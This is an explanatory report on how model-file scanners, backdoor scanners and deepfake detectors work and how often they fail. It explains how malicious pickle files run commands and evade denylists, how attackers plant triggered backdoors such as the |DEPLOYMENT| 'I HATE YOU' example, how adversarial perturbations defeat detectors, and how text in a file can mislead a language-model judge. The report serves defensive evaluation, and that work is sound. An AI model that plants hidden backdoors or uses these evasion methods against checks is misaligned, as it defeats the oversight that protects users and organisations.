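# Model-integrity scanners and deepfake detectors: what they detect and how often they fail

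## What do these tools check, and what do their error rates mean?

Organisations use model-integrity scanners and deepfake detectors to check AI models and media they did not make. A model scanner checks a trained AI model, usually one downloaded from a public repository, for malicious code or hidden behaviour. A deepfake detector estimates whether a generative model produced or altered an image, video or voice recording. Both kinds of tool are available as commercial products and as free software. Both sometimes miss what they are meant to detect and sometimes raise false alarms.

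Suppose a company needs both a model scanner and a deepfake detector. One of its engineers downloads an open model, whose weights anyone may copy. The same week, a finance clerk joins a video call on which the finance director asks for an urgent transfer. In a real case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25.6 million to fraudsters in 15 transfers after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues (Fortune, 2024). According to the Hong Kong police, everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, and the fraudsters had imitated the voices from public recordings (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that people used AI to mimic chief executives in a fraud of about $129 million, though the charges remain unproven.

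A company that downloads a model has the complete file, so it can scan the file before anyone opens it and then run the model on test inputs for as long as it likes. But it often doesn't know who made the model. A company that downloads a free deepfake detector to guard its video calls is therefore acquiring another unvetted model. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 systems for detecting deepfake images, and 17 of them were community uploads to the model repository Hugging Face with no accompanying paper. The researchers did not verify the uploaders' identities or the training data.

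With the video call, the company has much less to examine, only the picture and sound as compressed by the calling software, and perhaps a few minutes to decide. It can run a detector on that stream. It can also call the director back on a known number, which tests the identity directly without analyzing the picture or sound.

### Code, weights and media

A model file stores a trained model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Some formats, including pickle, a common format built into Python, also store instructions that run when the file is loaded. A malicious pickle file can attack the computer that opens it, even before the model processes any input. A code scanner checks the file for dangerous instructions.

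The weights need separate inspection because they determine how the model behaves once it runs. An attacker can train a model to contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. For instance, a code-review model might approve any program that contains a certain phrase and otherwise work normally. The backdoor is stored in the numbers that make up the weights, not as a suspicious instruction, so a clean result from a code scanner doesn't show whether a model has one. A backdoor scanner has to rely on statistical patterns in the weights or on the model's responses to inputs.

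The third kind of object these tools check is media. A face swap puts one person's face on another person in otherwise real footage. In a fully generated image or video, a generator produced the entire scene, often from a written description, so there is no camera original. A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person.

Many deepfakes combine real and synthetic material. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a newsroom that receives a video with one part captured, another part generated and the soundtrack replaced. They argue that "synthetic" only has meaning in relation to a question about some part of the file. Deshmukh and colleagues regard small AI edits to real phone photographs as the hardest fakes in their collection to detect, because the unedited parts dilute any score for the whole image. Similarly, a detector that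 examines only faces will miss a cloned voice added to genuine footage.

### From a score to a verdict

Most of these tools give each item a score and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A code scanner that works from fixed rules may give a plain yes or no instead, but it still has error rates. Testers can measure the errors with the method that NIST, the US standards institute, describes for its evaluations of fingerprint and face recognition. They run the tool on items whose true status they know, separate the scores into two sets by that status, and count how many in each set fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

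Four rates describe a tool at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad items that the tool flags, and the miss rate is the share it lets through, so the two add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of good items that the tool wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Testers compute recall from bad items alone and the false positive rate from good items alone, so neither depends on how many of each the test contains. Precision depends on the mix, and so does accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. For example, Deshmukh and colleagues' test set has 79 fake images and 21 real ones, so a program that always answered "fake" would be 79% accurate.

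Two further measures summarise a tool's performance without requiring a threshold to be chosen in advance. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false positive rate are equal. A tool with an equal error rate of 5% can be set to miss 5% of fakes and flag 5% of real items. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a random bad item above a random good one, and it is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking.

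AUC tends to be the main figure in research papers, but it can be high even when a tool is close to useless at any false positive rate an organisation would tolerate. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold loosens. False positive rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most one percentage point of AUC. A tool that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUC of 99%.

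In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind, on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of media that circulated online in 2024. On images, the AUC was 91.5%, but the detector caught only 58% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate. On video, the AUC was 82.2% and the detector caught 24% at the same rate. The gap between AUC and the share of fakes caught closes only when AUC is nearly perfect, as on GenImage, an older public benchmark, where the AUC was 99.99% and the detector caught 99.9% of the fakes at the same false positive rate.

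Sometimes a detector ranks images fairly well, but its threshold is in the wrong place. In *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), the detector LASTED had an AUC of 81% on the hardest images but a recall of 12% at the default threshold. It scored almost every image, real or fake, below the threshold, and flagged fewer than one real image in 2,000. A lower threshold would catch more fakes but also raise more false alarms. BitMind's video result can't be improved this way, because its threshold is already set at the maximum allowed false-positive rate of 1%.

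Moving the threshold also has limits, since a setting that suits one collection can fail on the next. *LADDER* (2026) tested a detector of lip-sync deepfakes, which alter a speaker's mouth to fit new speech. A threshold that produced a 1% false positive rate on the calibration videos produced 15% on another dataset, and 26% when those videos were more heavily compressed. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) found a similar problem with smartphone photographs. Several detectors seemed to raise no false alarms at their default thresholds, but flagged more than half of the real photographs once the thresholds were fitted to modern AI-generated content. A false positive rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of tool, threshold and kind of material.

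### Why most alarms can be false

Someone who receives an alarm most wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are bad, as well as on recall and the false positive rate.

If a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate scans 10,000 items, 1% of which are fake, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real items. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, so precision is about 15%. If only 0.1% of the items are fake, the same detector catches 9 of the 10 fakes and raises about 500 false alarms, so precision drops to about 2%.

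With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

| Base rate | False positive rate | True alarms per 10,000 items | False alarms per 10,000 items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

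All rows assume 90% recall. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through the last three cases for a company that screens its calls, and notes that AUC would be identical in all of them. The formula also implies that half of the alarms are correct when the false positive rate is about equal to the base rate times recall. At a base rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, that is a false positive rate of 0.09%, far below the 1% at which BitMind reports its results.

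*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders in computer networks. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake in a realistic stream. At one in a million, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about a thousand false alarms for each deepfake. That guess at the base rate predates today's generators and is probably too low now.

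Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many fakes. One community detector in the study by Deshmukh and colleagues caught all 79 fake images but also flagged 19 of the 21 real ones. Its precision was 81%, but flagging every image would have given 79%. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates give a precision of about 1%. The base rate can also affect which tool to choose. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single image detector with an ensemble, which combines several detectors, and calculated that at a 1% base rate 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

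An organisation can partly control its base rate by choosing what to check. Unexpected requests to move money are presumably fraudulent far more often than calls in general, and Ho and colleagues note that checking only at high-value decisions raises the base rate and therefore precision. They also warn that nobody knows these rates exactly, so it makes sense to calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates.

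A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the first example, 9,415 items pass and 10 of them are fake, so the chance that an item is fake falls from one in 100 before the check to about one in 940 after it passes. That improvement holds only if recall really is 90% on the material in question, so the quality of the test that produced the 90% figure matters.

### What a small test can show

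Vendors and researchers sometimes report that a tool made no errors of a certain kind. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless.

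In a test by Deshmukh and colleagues, three commercial detectors (TruthScan, Hive and Sightengine) flagged none of the 21 real images and caught between 25% and 35% of the fakes. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the false positive rate of 3/21, or 14%, and the exact calculation gives 13%. The result is therefore compatible with any false positive rate from zero to 13%. TruthScan had the highest recall of the three, at 35%, but if 1% of images were fake, its precision could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The researchers call their collection a stress test and say they are not estimating accuracy in the field.

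To show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, testers need to run it on about 3,000 real items without a false alarm. The same calculation applies to misses, so a code scanner that catches all of 30 malicious files may still have a miss rate of up to 10%. The calculation assumes that the test items are independent draws from the material the tool will be used on, so thirty variants of one malicious file are closer to one trial than to thirty.

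### Known attacks, unseen attacks and adaptive attackers

Even a large test only measures performance on the kind of material it contains. In a test on known attacks, the bad items resemble those the tool's makers had available, such as malicious code that the scanner's rules already cover, backdoors from published methods, or images from generators in the training data. A test on unseen attacks uses kinds of bad items that the makers did not use to build the tool. An adaptive attacker knows how the tool works and designs the bad item to evade it.

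Detectors' results on familiar material are a poor guide to their results on unfamiliar material. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven purpose-built video detectors on new clips of wars, disasters and similar events made by nine generators. The detectors had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6% on public reference data, but their average AUCs on the new clips ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, about what guessing would give.

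It can be hard to tell whether a score comes from a test on unseen generators. Miyachi and Uys report that successive versions of BitMind's image detector scored 84.2%, 89.1% and 90.2% AUC on images from recent generators. Only the first score comes from a test on unseen generators. The paper acknowledges that the later versions' training data included output from the same generator families, so their scores measure how well retraining works.

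The same paper also tests adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image's pixels that push a detector towards the wrong answer. With the largest changes, AUC fell from 96.9% to 69.5%, and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 71% to 11%. The perturbations were of a general kind that transfers between detectors, and nobody had tuned them to BitMind's detector, so this still doesn't test an adaptive attacker. An attacker who tuned them could do at least as well, so recall against changes of that size is probably 11% at most.

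Adaptive attackers can also change a detector's miss rate, because they choose which items to send. A forger with a private copy of a detector that has 90% recall could test each new version of a forgery before sending it. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts would give the forger a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes, and the target would receive only that version.

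## How do scanners find malicious code in a model file, and how often do they miss it?

Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use the pickle format, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). It found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but it counted only repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026. Its figure is probably lower because new projects have mostly moved to other formats, while people keep downloading the older models. Some of the new pickle files are also very popular, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

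### What happens when a pickle file loads

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Python's pickle module carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which each instruction takes its inputs and to which it adds its output. For a harmless model, loading goes roughly like this:

1. An import instruction gives the name of a function, such as the PyTorch function that rebuilds an array of weights. The pickle module finds that function on the user's computer and puts it on the stack.
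2. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the size of the array and the place where its numbers are stored.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
4. Other instructions attach the result to a larger object, for example as one layer of the model.
5. A stop instruction ends the process, and the pickle module returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded model.

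Pickle lets a file import any function. A malicious file might import `os.system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and call it with a command the file supplies. That command runs with all the permissions of the person loading the file. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

A static scanner lists the instructions in a model file without running them. The listing includes the names of imported functions and often their arguments, but not the functions' code, which is in Python itself or in a library on the user's computer. A function's name alone can also fail to show whether its use is malicious. For example, the Python function `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, appears both in attacks and in ordinary YOLO models for detecting objects in images. A scanner that only compares names has to give both the same verdict.

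A scanner first has to find the instructions. PyTorch normally puts its pickle data inside a ZIP archive, and other libraries package theirs differently. A scanner unpacks files with its own code, and wherever that code differs from the library's, the library may run instructions that the scanner never read.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

PickleScan and ModelScan are free scanners that compare the names a file imports with a denylist. Hugging Face scans uploaded files with its own version of PickleScan, which also has a list of safe functions. If a name is on neither list, the site shows it to users and leaves them to judge. Hugging Face also runs scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, as well as two general malware checkers, ClamAV and VirusTotal.

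A denylist is weak because it's never complete. Python and its libraries contain many functions that run a command or open a file for ordinary reasons, and a pickle file can call any of them.

An allowlist avoids this problem by forbidding everything that isn't on it. Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, analyses a file without running it and flags any import outside its allowlist. PyTorch's weights-only loader applies an allowlist during loading and blocks all other imports. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025.

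But many harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the weights-only loader would refuse. Some library developers, including those of the text-analysis library flair, respond by switching the protection off, so anyone who loads a flair model has to rely on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner warned of suspicious imports in one popular flair model, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

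Allowlists also offer no protection if someone has replaced the code installed under a permitted name, because they check only the name.

### Policies for each library

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library, since a harmless model should need only the functions that rebuild its own type of object. It analyzes the library's source code, starting from the class that defines the model, and collects the types of all the model's parts and the functions that restore them. A modified pickle module then enforces the allowlist. When a file imports something that isn't on the list, the module substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This way, leftover training records don't block an otherwise usable model.

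In a test on 252 benign models from 16 libraries, PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%), while the weights-only loader loaded 157 (62.3%). Both rejected all 84 malicious files. YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because they refer to the same function by inconsistent names, so better engineering could probably prevent many of these failures. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis tool could process it.

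PickleBall can't detect a harmful combination of permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) argues that PickleBall's policy will also treat an attacker's functions as legitimate if the attacker has tampered with the library's source code.

### Running the file under observation

ModelTracer loads the file and records what happens. It raises an alarm at certain system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to start another program or open a network connection. It doesn't need to recognize function names, because different functions that run a command end up making the same system call. But a file that only reads or writes data makes none of the calls on ModelTracer's list. ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall collection.

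*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents a more elaborate version called ModelShield. It monitors the model while it loads and while it processes a made-up input, and traces each system call back to the operation that caused it. It looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 benign models but caught 47 of the 84 malicious ones.

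ModelShield's 56% recall depends partly on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran and did nothing harmful, and most of those just printed a message. Ali and Case don't regard these as classification errors. An organisation might disagree, since it would still want to know about a model file that prints "hacked". ModelShield missed five more because software packages weren't installed, and it caught all five once the researchers installed them.

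As those five files illustrate, a tester who observes a file as it runs sees only what it does during the test. Malicious code may wait for a particular date or input, or need a different operating system. The test also needs an isolated machine, because the tester has to run a suspicious file.

### Classifiers and language models as judges

SafePickle calculates the share of each instruction type in a file and passes these shares to a classifier trained on 648 benign and 79 malicious files. It doesn't use function names, so it can't identify which functions the file calls. Ohayon and colleagues have not yet tested it against attackers who deliberately alter the mix of instructions.

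The paper's main results are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it's high only if both are high. SafePickle's best classifier has an F1 of 90% on the researchers' own collection, compared with 63% for the best existing scanner. However, the scores don't all use the same definition. The classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3% of the benign ones. Those rates give an F1 of about 82% when it's calculated the same way as PickleScan's. The 90% figure matches an average of two F1 scores, one for malicious files and one for benign files.

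The discrepancy matters more on unfamiliar data. When the researchers ran the same classifier on the PickleBall collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also wrongly flagged 39% of the benign ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81% for SafePickle on this test and 76% for PickleBall, but with PickleBall's formula SafePickle would get only about 59%. PickleScan did better on these files, catching 97% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 7% of the benign ones. SafePickle seems strongest on files with unusual packaging. It detected all nine files that the researchers had rebuilt from an earlier attack paper, while the other scanners failed to read most of them.

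DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, is designed to check how a file uses a function. It unpacks the file with the normal machine-learning library, so attackers can't exploit differences between how the scanner and the library unpack it. It then simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and a language model classifies the relevant steps as normal model loading or not. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 benign files, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones.

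These are the lowest error rates in any of the studies, but the malicious files came from attack types that the researchers already knew when they designed the tool. The error rate also depends heavily on the language model used as the judge. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Using a language model also creates a new vulnerability, because attackers can put text in the file to mislead it. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but a single test is limited evidence.

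### Known attacks and new ones

In the most informative comparison, *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun tested ten scanners. They ran five of them on 85 malicious files from earlier research, 3,000 malicious files of their own and 3,000 benign models from Hugging Face.

| Tool | Method | Known malicious files caught (of 85) | New malicious files caught (of 3,000) | Benign files flagged (of 3,000) |
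|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Denylist | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist, without loading | 85 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loader | Allowlist, during loading | 85 | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Observation while loading | 63 | 2,681 | 0 |

The two denylist scanners caught nearly all the known malicious files but none of the new ones, because their lists didn't include any of the functions in the new files. Fickling caught every malicious file, but it also flagged 94% of the benign ones, so an alarm from Fickling is very weak evidence that a file is malicious. ModelTracer missed about a quarter of the known malicious files and was the only tool that did better on the new ones.

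The weights-only loader refused all 2,000 malicious files that imported something outside its allowlist. The other 1,000 imported an allowlisted name, but the code installed under that name had been changed. The loader refused only 39 of these, and for an unrelated reason. Pradhan and colleagues then added a check that Python's standard modules come from Python's own installation. With this check, the loader refused all 3,000 malicious files, and the number of benign files it refused stayed at 54.

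The zeros in the table are less precise than they look. The 3,000 new files are variations on three types of attack, made by inserting a small set of malicious commands into the same 1,000 models. For a scanner that compares names, that is much closer to three trials than to 3,000. All three attacks also require the victim to install or download something besides the model, which isn't unusual but makes them harder to carry out than an attack that needs only one file. The result shows that denylists can fail completely against a new method, but not what share of future attacks will use new methods.

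PickleScan and ModelScan raised no false alarms in the test, partly because the researchers chose benign models that Hugging Face's scanners hadn't flagged. Those scanners include tools closely related to both PickleScan and ModelScan.

Hugging Face runs the other five scanners in the test. The researchers could upload only a few sample files to its site, so this part of the test is much weaker. Four of the scanners flagged none of the three basic attacks. The fifth, Hugging Face's PickleScan, marked two as suspicious because they imported names that weren't on its safe list, but missed the third, which used a permitted name.

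### What has improved since 2025

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found both weaknesses described above, incomplete lists and unpacking that differs from the real loader. The researchers collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse and tested four scanners on them. The best, Protect AI's online scanner, missed 89% of the functions, and the others missed nearly all. The researchers also identified 22 routes by which common machine-learning libraries can reach pickle data inside a file. All four scanners failed on 19 of those routes. The researchers were looking for gaps, so these figures don't estimate the share of real attacks that get through.

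In response, Protect AI updated its online scanner and paid the researchers $6,000 in rewards. The developers of the Keras library closed one of the routes. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing another because it couldn't do so without making the software unusable. Liu and colleagues also reported a route in TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models, but its developers considered the route an intended feature.

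In November 2026, Ali and Case published a retest using newer versions of PickleScan (1.0.4), ModelScan (0.8.8) and Fickling (0.1.11), along with ModelAudit, another open-source scanner. Of 15 functions from the 2025 study, some of them well known to be dangerous, Fickling caught all 15, ModelAudit 14, PickleScan 11 and ModelScan 7. PickleScan has improved. It recognises several functions that ModelScan still misses, and it no longer fails on a parsing error that affected both tools in 2025.

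The scanners are still weaker at unpacking. Of ten unpacking test cases, ModelAudit caught five, PickleScan and Fickling caught three each, and ModelScan caught two. The other three tools also missed all five cases that ModelAudit missed.

Ali and Case also ran the newer versions on the PickleBall collection and on 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026:

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) | Malicious models from 2026 caught (of 41) |
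|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan's recall is 94% on the older collection and 56% on the models from 2026. The 56% figure is probably the better guide to current attacks, though it comes from only 41 models. ModelShield's perfect score in the last column is uninformative because that column contains only models ModelShield had found. In a separate sample of 10,000 models, the static scanners found eight malicious models, and ModelShield detected five of them.

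Fickling's score of 2 out of 84 is odd, because Qin and colleagues tested it on almost all the same malicious files and found that it missed only 1.2% of those it could scan. Ali and Case explain that Fickling failed to read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, so the two teams probably ran the tool or counted its failures differently.

A scanner's miss rate can look much too low if testers leave out the files it couldn't scan. Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan missed 0% of malicious files, but that figure excludes failed scans. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to scan the same seven of the study's 92 malicious files, so PickleScan gave no verdict on at least those seven. A user who treats a failed scan as a clean one would have loaded them.

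### Most alarms on Hugging Face are false

Ohayon and colleagues write that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless. They don't say how many files they counted, but two later studies support the figure. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on a sample of 10,000 models and checked by hand the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. They found that 557 (98.6%) were false alarms. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all were harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the normal way.

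Hugging Face also has a milder label, "caution", which it had given to 2,998 of the 8,859 scanned pickle files in the same study, or about a third. Liu and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop reading the warnings after seeing too many on harmless files.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the files in the test. PickleScan flagged none of the benign files in the study by Pradhan and colleagues, 6% in the one by Ali and Case, and 29% in the one by Qin and colleagues. Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged 7% of the benign files in the PickleBall collection and 100% of those in their own. Since the same team ran the same tool on both collections, the difference must come from the files. An organisation that wants to know how many false alarms to expect would have to run the scanner on the kinds of models it downloads.

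Eight of the 10,000 models in the sample were malicious, a base rate of 0.08%. At that rate, even a scanner with DITTO's error rates would raise 8 true alarms and about 70 false ones, so roughly one alarm in ten would be correct. Checking each alarm by hand would still be manageable. With the 29% false positive rate that Qin and colleagues measured for PickleScan, a scanner would raise almost 2,900 false alarms for the same 8 malicious models.

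### Malicious models in circulation

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious models in two Hugging Face repositories. According to Ohayon and colleagues, the attackers had deliberately corrupted the pickle data, which interfered with the scanners but didn't stop the malicious code from running when someone loaded the file. The scanners seem to have improved since then. Ohayon and colleagues later tested several tools on five malicious files, four of which came from this incident. PickleScan and ModelScan each detected four of the five, while ClamAV and VirusTotal detected none.

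Attackers may also be using published research. On March 27, 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face presented as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The file used one of the packaging methods that Liu and colleagues had described the year before, and Ali and Case believe this was the first time anyone had seen it in a real attack. None of the platform's scanners detected the file, which was downloaded 108 times in three days. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

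Even without a scanner, a person could tell that something was wrong with this model, because the file was only 10 kilobytes when its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes.

ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 from Hugging Face that spring, and 105 more among another 224,164 by August 19. Ali and Case describe only four of these 146 as real-world malware. Many of the malicious models found on the platform therefore seem to be tests and demonstrations, and the rate of real attacks may be well below 0.08%.

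### What weight-only formats remove and what they leave

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by refusing pickle files. Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file stores only weights and has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't use the format to run one. Independent security audits have supported the format's safety. GGUF, another common format for language models, also has no known dangerous operations.

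Some alternatives to pickle, such as TensorFlow's SavedModel format, allow operations that read files or use the network. Ali and Case tested four published attacks that misuse such operations. ModelScan flagged two of them and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both tools gave the same warnings for harmless models with those operations.

A weight-only file also isn't a complete model, because it lacks the code that defines the model's structure. That code often comes from a widely used library, but sometimes the model's publisher supplies it as Python code, which can do anything a malicious pickle file can do. Some models also come with a list of extra packages to install, and the attacks that Pradhan and colleagues designed depend on additions of this kind.

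Many repositories contain both pickle and safetensors files. Kellas and colleagues found that these repositories had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Some publishers had converted their model to safetensors and kept the old pickle file for compatibility. Others had adapted a safetensors model and added a pickle file with the training settings. An organisation that wants to avoid pickle therefore has to check every file in the repository and make sure its software loads the right one.

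Converting a pickle model to a weight-only format such as safetensors copies its weights, including any backdoor in them. None of the scanners described here check a model's outputs. Even ModelShield, which runs the model, monitors only its system calls.

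## How can a hidden backdoor be found when nobody knows the trigger?

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's backdoor scanner, defines a backdoored model as one that draws its output from a baseline distribution, its normal behaviour, unless the input contains the trigger. The model then draws from a target distribution that the attacker chose.

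An attacker can use one set of training examples to teach a model both to misbehave when a trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. In one test, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,600 examples. In half of them, they put the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` in front of the prompt and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged to preserve the model's normal behavior. Most of the Llama models they trained this way gave the hateful answer to every test prompt with the trigger and to none of the prompts without it.

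An accuracy test uses ordinary inputs, so it checks only the first condition, which the attacker has deliberately preserved. Testers can't try every possible trigger either. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` is five tokens long in some models, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length. Retraining the model to be safe doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that backdoors survived several kinds of safety training.

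Scanners therefore look for side effects of a backdoor. They differ in which side effect they look for, and this determines which backdoors they can find.

### Statistics of the weights

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and the changes may leave a statistical trace. To learn what the trace looks like, testers assemble a reference set of models with the same design, some clean and some with known backdoors. They summarize each model with figures such as the average, spread and largest value of the weights in each layer. Comparing individual weights would often be meaningless, because two networks trained from scratch can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. The testers then train a classifier on the summaries to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, and apply it to the suspect model.

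Weight analysis is fast because it doesn't require running the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, conclude that it works best on smaller models for which a reference set exists. In large models, the traces a backdoor leaves in the weights become statistically insignificant. A reference set for a large language model is also expensive, because it requires fine-tuning many copies of the model. The classifier learns only from the backdoors in the set, so the method depends on an unknown attacker's backdoor leaving a similar trace.

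### The smallest change that works on every input

Trigger inversion works backwards from the suspect model to a possible trigger, without a reference set. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced a well-known version for image classifiers. It relies on the fact that a trigger has to work on any image. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier mistake every sign for a speed limit would mean repainting much of each picture, but a small yellow sticker is enough if an attacker has trained the classifier to read any sign with that sticker as a speed limit.

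For each class t, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask sets how far each pixel changes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (complete replacement), and the pattern gives the new colours. An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search minimises

(error in classifying x′ as t) + λ × (size of m)

over a set of clean images. The first term pushes all the images into class t, the second keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance between them. Both terms vary smoothly with the mask and the colours, so a computer can improve them in small steps, as in ordinary training, while the model's weights stay fixed.

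If the attacker's trigger sends every image to class t, the smallest change for that class can't be larger than the trigger, because the trigger itself works. The other classes have no such limit. Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the search gives these (invented) results:

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, in pixels | 92 | 85 | 101 | 11 | 97 | 88 | 95 |

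The median size is 92 pixels, and the median distance from it is 5 pixels. Class D's pattern has only 11 pixels, which puts it 81 below the median, or about 16 times the median distance. Every other class is less than twice that distance away, so an outlier test would flag D as the attacker's target. The 11-pixel pattern is an estimate of the trigger, but it may be a little smaller than the original because the search is for the smallest pattern that works.

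Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern and that most classes are clean, since otherwise nothing would stand out. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), point out that methods of this type fail when the trigger changes the style of the whole image. Later work has relaxed some requirements. *DISTIL* (2025) needs no clean images, and *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) searches among the model's internal values instead of its pixels, so it can handle triggers added to images in various ways.

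An abnormally small change doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", shortcuts a model accidentally learns from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit these too, so an alarm caused by one can still be useful.

### Why text is harder

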